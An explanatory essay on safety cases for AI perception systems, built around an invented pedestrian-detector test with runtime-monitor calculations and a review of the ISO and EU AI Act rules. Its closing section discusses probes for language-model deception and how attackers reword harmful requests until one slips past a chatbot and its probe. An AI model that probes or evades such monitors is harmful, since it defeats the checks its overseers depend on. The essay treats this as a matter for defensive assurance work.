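A failure count or a heatmap can support a safety case only once someone states what it is meant to show. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that many safety cases do this with claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that is true or false, evidence is a fact that others can check, and an argument is the reason the evidence supports the claim. For example, "The detector finds pedestrians at night" is a claim, and a test on 1,000 night frames is evidence. The argument must include a reason to think those frames resemble the nights when the car will drive.

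Internal readings can support claims when engineers look for the causes of hazards, when they check a requirement before release, while the car is driving, and when the manufacturer collects data from cars already sold. In an invented test that illustrates all four uses, engineers run a pedestrian detector on 10,000 frames, each showing a pedestrian in the car's path and close enough that the car has to react. The detector misses the pedestrian in 200 frames, or 2%. Only 1,000 of the frames come from night drives, but they account for 90 of the misses.

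### Finding the cause of a hazard

Suppose the manufacturer claims to know why the detector misses pedestrians at night and to have removed the cause. An engineer has used HUDD to group the 90 misses, and the largest group shows people in dark clothing. In similar frames where the detector did find the person, heatmaps highlight pale trousers and shoes, so dark clothing looks like the cause.

For such a claim, Lee and colleagues describe a root-cause argument, which includes what the engineers observed, the competing explanations, and the experiments that decided between them, such as ablations. It must then show that the remedy removes the hazard and that the manufacturer has installed it. Including competing explanations is essential because this kind of reasoning is prone to confirmation bias.

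In the example, the engineer recreates the 90 scenes in a simulator and changes one thing at a time. When she gives the pedestrians pale clothing, the detector still misses 80 of them. When she keeps the clothing dark but lengthens the camera's exposure, it misses only 30. The exposure setting is the main cause, although the clothing explanation fitted the pictures, so training on more photographs of dark coats would achieve little. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that very different conditions can trigger the same wrong output, and each may need its own remedy.

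An assessor would object that the engineer has explained only the failures she found, and that 30 of those remain. She can partly answer this by going through a list of known weaknesses and looking for causes that none of her clusters contain. Abrecht and colleagues at the car supplier Bosch list fourteen such weaknesses, grouped by whether the source is the open world, the data, the network or the way engineers evaluate it.

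### Checking a requirement before release

The requirement "detect pedestrians" is too vague to test. A testable requirement specifies the distance, the smallest person the detector must recognize, and how much of the body may be hidden. Some requirements concern how the detector arrives at its answer. If most pedestrians in the training images are on zebra crossings, the manufacturer may require that the detector not rely on the stripes to recognize a pedestrian.

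To support this claim, the engineer can find the channels that respond to stripes, set them to zero and run the test again. If the detector still finds 97% of the pedestrians, compared with 98% before, it depends little on those channels. If it finds only 70%, it probably fails the requirement, even if its heatmaps look convincing.

She should test the detector directly on pedestrians who are nowhere near a crossing. If she has enough such images, that result is better evidence than the ablation, which is most useful when the images are scarce. An assessor would also ask whether she found every channel that carries the information, since networks often store it in several places.

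### A worked argument for a runtime monitor

Lee and colleagues describe a type of claim that suits runtime monitors, namely that a system is safe as long as it stays within limits its developers have validated, and that it moves to a safe state when it detects that it has left them. For the detector, the manufacturer might support such a claim with a narrower one, that in no more than 0.2% of relevant frames the detector misses the pedestrian and no alarm is raised.

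The calculation is short. Let m be the share of relevant frames in which the detector misses the pedestrian, and s the share of those misses on which the monitor stays silent:

r = m · s = 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002

In the test, the monitor raises an alarm on 180 of the 200 misses. The 20 it fails to detect make up 0.2% of the 10,000 frames.

The 10% must be measured on the detector's actual misses. A supplier may instead have measured how often the monitor fails to flag fog, unfamiliar objects or artificial noise, and those rates can be much lower. If the monitor gave no warning on 34% of the actual misses, as in *TRIM*'s own test, the result would be 0.68%. Using a rate from other cases assumes that the detector's misses are no harder for the monitor to flag than those cases.

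The sample also limits the claim. If the 10,000 frames were independent, 20 uncaught misses would be compatible with a true rate of up to 0.29%, at 95% confidence. But frames from one drive are not independent, and if the 20 misses came from only three pedestrians, each on camera for about a second, the uncertainty would be far greater.

Even a precise average holds only for the conditions in the test:

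| | Relevant frames | Missed by detector | Missed without alarm | Share of frames missed without alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 9,000 | 110 | 4 | 0.04% |
| Night | 1,000 | 90 | 16 | 1.6% |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 20 | 0.2% |

A company that bought the car for night deliveries would face a rate eight times as high as the one in the claim. Both the detector and the monitor do worse at night, as one would expect when the monitor reads the detector's own layers. The monitor fails to flag 18% of the detector's misses at night, compared with 4% during the day. The manufacturer should therefore set a separate limit for night driving or exclude it from the claim.

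The calculation also treats every alarm as a rescue. If f is the share of alarms on real misses after which the car stops in time, the share of frames without protection is

r = m · [s + (1 − s)(1 − f)]

With f = 0.8, this gives 0.02 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or 0.56%. A perfect monitor would still leave 0.4%, so the manufacturer would gain more from an earlier alarm or a faster fallback than from a more accurate monitor.

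An assessor could accept all of this and still ask whether 0.2% is safe. At ten frames per second, a pedestrian who is in view for three seconds appears in 30 frames. Missing her in one frame may do no harm, but missing her in all 30 could kill her. A per-frame rate is the same whether one pedestrian is missed 30 times or 30 pedestrians are missed once each, so the main claim should use a rate per encounter with a pedestrian. The safety case also needs a claim that the car's needless braking is acceptable, since the driver behind may not stop in time.

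### Evidence from cars on the road

After release, the manufacturer has to show that the rates from the test still hold. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) sets out a way to combine evidence from before and after release. Its measure is the probability that a system fails on a random demand. For the detector and its monitor, a demand would be an encounter with a pedestrian. Evidence from development gives an assessor some initial confidence, and records of operation then raise or lower it.

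Suppose that the manufacturer wants 95% confidence that the detector and monitor together fail in at most p = 0.2% of encounters. Before the cars drive anywhere, the assessor has confidence θ that the failure probability is no higher than ε = 0.02%. She commits herself to nothing else. Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, which assumes the worst that is compatible with her belief. If she is right, the failure probability is exactly ε, and if she is wrong, it is just above p, where it is hardest to detect. After n encounters without a failure, her confidence in the claim is

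C = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

If θ is 0.5, she needs 1,634 encounters without a failure to reach 95%. If θ is 0.8, she needs 865. So internal evidence that justified a higher initial confidence would reduce the amount of driving the manufacturer has to analyse.

But there is no accepted way to turn a clean ablation result into a value for θ. Zhao and colleagues derive their initial confidence from other evidence, such as formal proofs of robustness, and their safety case includes interpretability as a goal but gives no argument to support it. Their method also assumes that the network stays fixed, conditions do not change and encounters are independent. Retraining the detector would undermine the first assumption, and selling the car in a new country would undermine the second.

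The assessor's main objection would be that nobody knows the right answers. A car that drives for a year without an accident may have missed many pedestrians who got out of the way. To find those misses, people have to label the car's recordings, and they can label only a fraction of them.

Internal readings can help the manufacturer choose which recordings to label. Abrecht and colleagues mention the arrival of electric scooters, which many datasets lack, so a detector would generally classify the riders as pedestrians. Because riders move much faster than people on foot, this error could mislead the software that predicts their movement. If the activations for riders form a distinct group, the manufacturer may notice the problem before it causes an accident. The manufacturer should also label a random sample of recordings.

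Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies on safety cases and structured arguments, most of them about AI, and found that no more than 10% linked their claims to monitoring and decisions after release.

### What the road vehicle standards say

The standards do not require introspection, though developers can easily cite them as if they did. Abrecht and colleagues describe two relevant duties in ISO 21448, the standard on functional insufficiencies. Clause 11 requires validation that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable. Clause 13 requires field monitoring while the vehicles are in use, both to check the earlier risk estimate and to find new risks. The manufacturer runs this monitoring over years. An alarm in the car that reads the network's activations can supply data for it, but installing the alarm does not fulfil the duty, and a manufacturer could do the monitoring without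 one.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, covers safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which is less settled than a full international standard. It describes properties of AI systems that a manufacturer can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. It concentrates on machine learning, but ISO states that it does not cover specific methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail. A manufacturer can therefore use activation readings as evidence for one of those properties, but cannot cite the document as a detailed method for obtaining those readings.

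The contents list of the 2024 draft includes a part on ISO's approach to metrics, measurements and thresholds, and another with examples of architectural measures, where a runtime monitor would naturally fit. The document excludes AI elements outside the vehicle, so it would not cover a server that analyses activations uploaded from cars, even though ISO gives field monitoring from outside the vehicle as an example of something that affects safety indirectly. ISO has listed the document for revision since February 2026, so it may soon change.

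### What European law says

The EU AI Act's *Recital 72* says that high-risk AI systems should enable deployers, the organisations that use them, to understand how the systems work. A recital gives the reasons for a law and creates no duty of its own. The duty is in *Article 13*, reproduced on the European Commission's website, which requires enough transparency for deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately. The article does not prescribe heatmaps, probes or any other technique, and clear instructions, known error rates and a well-explained alarm may do much to meet it.

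Article 72 requires providers to monitor a system after sale by collecting and analysing data about its performance. This is a process, like the field monitoring in ISO 21448, rather than an alarm. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) removed the Commission's power to impose a single template for the monitoring plan. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

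The same regulation postponed the rules for high-risk systems, and the route by which they reach a product depends on what the product is:

| Product | How the requirements apply | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses that the Act lists directly, such as recruitment | Directly | 2 December 2027 |
| Products in Section A of Annex I, such as laboratory diagnostic devices | Directly, with possible exemptions where other EU law gives equal protection | 2 August 2028 |
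| Machinery, such as a warehouse robot | Through new requirements in the machinery rules | By 2 August 2028 |
| Cars and aircraft | Through future rules for each sector | Depends on those rules |

The last row applies to the pedestrian detector. Cars belong to Section B of Annex I, and under the EU AI Act's *Article 2*, only a few provisions apply directly to high-risk systems in such products. Articles 13 and 72 are not among them. The Act therefore does not currently require a car's perception system to be explainable, but lawmakers must take its requirements into account when they write new rules for vehicles.

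The same detector in a warehouse robot will face stricter rules. The Commission must add requirements to the machinery rules that reflect those of the AI Act, including Article 72. The regulation defines a safety component as one meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure endangers people or property. A learned monitor that stops the robot seems to fit that definition, so the manufacturer may have to justify the monitor as carefully as the detector.

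Developers have few official standards to help them comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists only one finished harmonised standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. If a system follows a harmonised standard, the law presumes that it meets the corresponding requirements.

European aviation guidance is more specific. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, separates two needs for explanation. Engineers and accident investigators need to understand how the model behaves, while pilots need information they can use during a flight. The agency also wants systems to monitor whether their inputs stay within the conditions the developers designed for. An activation monitor could do this, but so could a check on altitude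 or image brightness. The paper is guidance for applicants and has no legal force of its own. The European Union now requires the Commission to take account of the AI Act's technical requirements, including the one on transparency, in more of its aviation rules.

### Reusable arguments

An assurance case pattern is a reusable argument with gaps for the details of a particular system. Ward and Habli published one for interpretability in 2020, *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning in Safety-Critical Systems*. Its main claim is that a model is interpretable enough for its context. To support this claim, developers must show that they chose the right method and format, and that the explanation suits the time, setting and audience.

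The safety case for a pedestrian detector needs separate claims for engineers, drivers and accident investigators, because a single claim that "the model is explainable" would hide their different needs. An engineer investigating missed pedestrians has hours and can use relevance scores for every layer. A driver has perhaps two seconds, so a heatmap on the dashboard would be useless to her, and a plain instruction to take over would be better. An accident investigator needs the activations from the seconds before a crash, which are available only if the car stored them.

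The argument pattern addresses whether an explanation suits its purpose. The choice of explanation method carries most of the risk, because an explanation can misdescribe the network even if it reaches the right person at the right time in a clear format. Developers using the pattern should therefore support their choice of method with tests such as weight randomisation or ablation.

Lee and colleagues treat internal evidence as one part of a safety case. They divide evidence into seven families, one of which, "mechanistic" evidence, includes attribution maps and feature tracing. They recommend that developers state how independent, recent, reproducible and representative each piece of evidence is, and how much of the system's use it covers. Each claim also needs an acceptance threshold and a list of events, such as retraining, that require new tests.

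Their review also shows that internal evidence is rare. It lists only six studies that explicitly use mechanistic evidence, a category that also includes the verification of subsystems, and about forty that use behavioural tests. Their templates are not yet proven for perception systems, because the case study concerns software that evaluates government tenders. They illustrate causal reasoning with a program that kept crashing until engineers repaired its memory management, but a neural network's errors seldom have a single cause that engineers can remove.

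### Whether explanations belong in the argument

One reason to include explanations in a safety case is that a test set contains a finite number of situations, and readings of a network's internals can show people where else to look. For example, HUDD's clusters drew attention to visible teeth, and descriptions of a language model's activations led researchers to faulty training examples.

Defenders can also point out that every safety case has to cover situations that were not tested. The engineer who lengthened the exposure tried it in 90 scenes, but the car will meet thousands of others. Unlike a pass rate alone, knowing why the detector failed gives her a reason to expect the fix to work in untested scenes and some idea of where it will not, such as when a longer exposure blurs a running child.

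Critics reply that the reason may be false. Some heatmaps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, and a probe can accurately detect information that the network does not use. A false explanation may be worse than none, because an assessor who believes it may accept fewer tests. People are also poor judges of explanations that match their expectations.

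The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they have different uses in mind. If an explanation suggests a hazard, the engineer can test for it, and she loses only some time if the explanation is wrong. If an explanation suggests that a hazard is absent, she may stop looking, and then only an accident would reveal a mistake. Engineers should therefore be free to add hazards to the list based on explanations, but should not remove any without an experiment.

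An explanation should be tested by an experiment that could disprove it. It is worth including in a safety case when it predicts results on images that were not used to produce it, as SEDE's conditions did. The safety case should then record both the explanation and the test, because the test shows that the explanation held, and the explanation indicates which other situations the test results may apply to.

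### Arguments about frontier language models

For the pedestrian detector, the engineer can define a miss and count both the misses and the alarms. Much of this does not work for the most capable language models because, according to Lee and colleagues, developers do not specify a model's abilities in advance and discover many of them only after training. Developers may not know a hazard exists until somebody finds a way to cause it.

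A second problem is that dangerous outputs are harder to label reliably than pedestrians in a picture. Two security experts may disagree on whether an answer gives real help to an attacker, and whether an answer is deceptive depends on what the model represents as true, which nobody can observe directly. Without reliable labels, a developer cannot measure m, the rate of dangerous outputs, or s, the share of them that a probe misses. She can measure both on deception she instructed the model to commit, but probes trained on one kind of deception often fail on another.

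Even a well-measured failure rate is less informative when people search for failures. Pedestrians don't try to evade a detector, but an attacker may keep rewording a harmful request until a chatbot answers it. Suppose a chatbot and its probe together let through 0.2% of harmful requests. An attacker who tries 500 independent variants has a 63% chance of at least one success, and can then share the wording that worked. The safety case therefore needs evidence about determined attackers, such as how many hours skilled testers spent before they found a way through, and a plan for closing such gaps quickly.

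Many language model developers resort to claiming that a new model is no more dangerous than the last. Lee and colleagues found that developers who make this claim often give too little information about how safe the older model was. Probes further complicate the comparison, since an old probe may raise fewer alarms on the new model only because it is out of date.

The evidence needed also depends on whether a claim is about the model or the controls around it. Lee and colleagues distinguish between a system that an external control blocks from doing something and one that refuses because of its training. A probe that blocks an answer is a control, and a developer can test it like any other filter. A claim that the model itself has no dangerous tendencies needs much stronger internal evidence. Finding no suspicious feature is weak support, because the tools may have missed one.

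A business that builds its product on another company's model is in an even weaker position, because the provider may change the model without notice and the business usually has no access to the activations. Its safety case can include internal evidence only if the provider supplies it, for example in a system card, and only for the version that the provider tested. The law offers little guidance on what to supply. According to the European Parliament's timeline, as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models and instead pointed developers to a code of practice.

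An argument like the one for the detector is still possible when the hazard is narrow. A developer can name a class of cyberattack, have experts label several thousand requests, fix the model version and the probe's threshold, and measure how many dangerous answers get past both the model and the probe. The measured values of m and s would hold only for that class of attack and for attackers no more inventive than the developer's testers.
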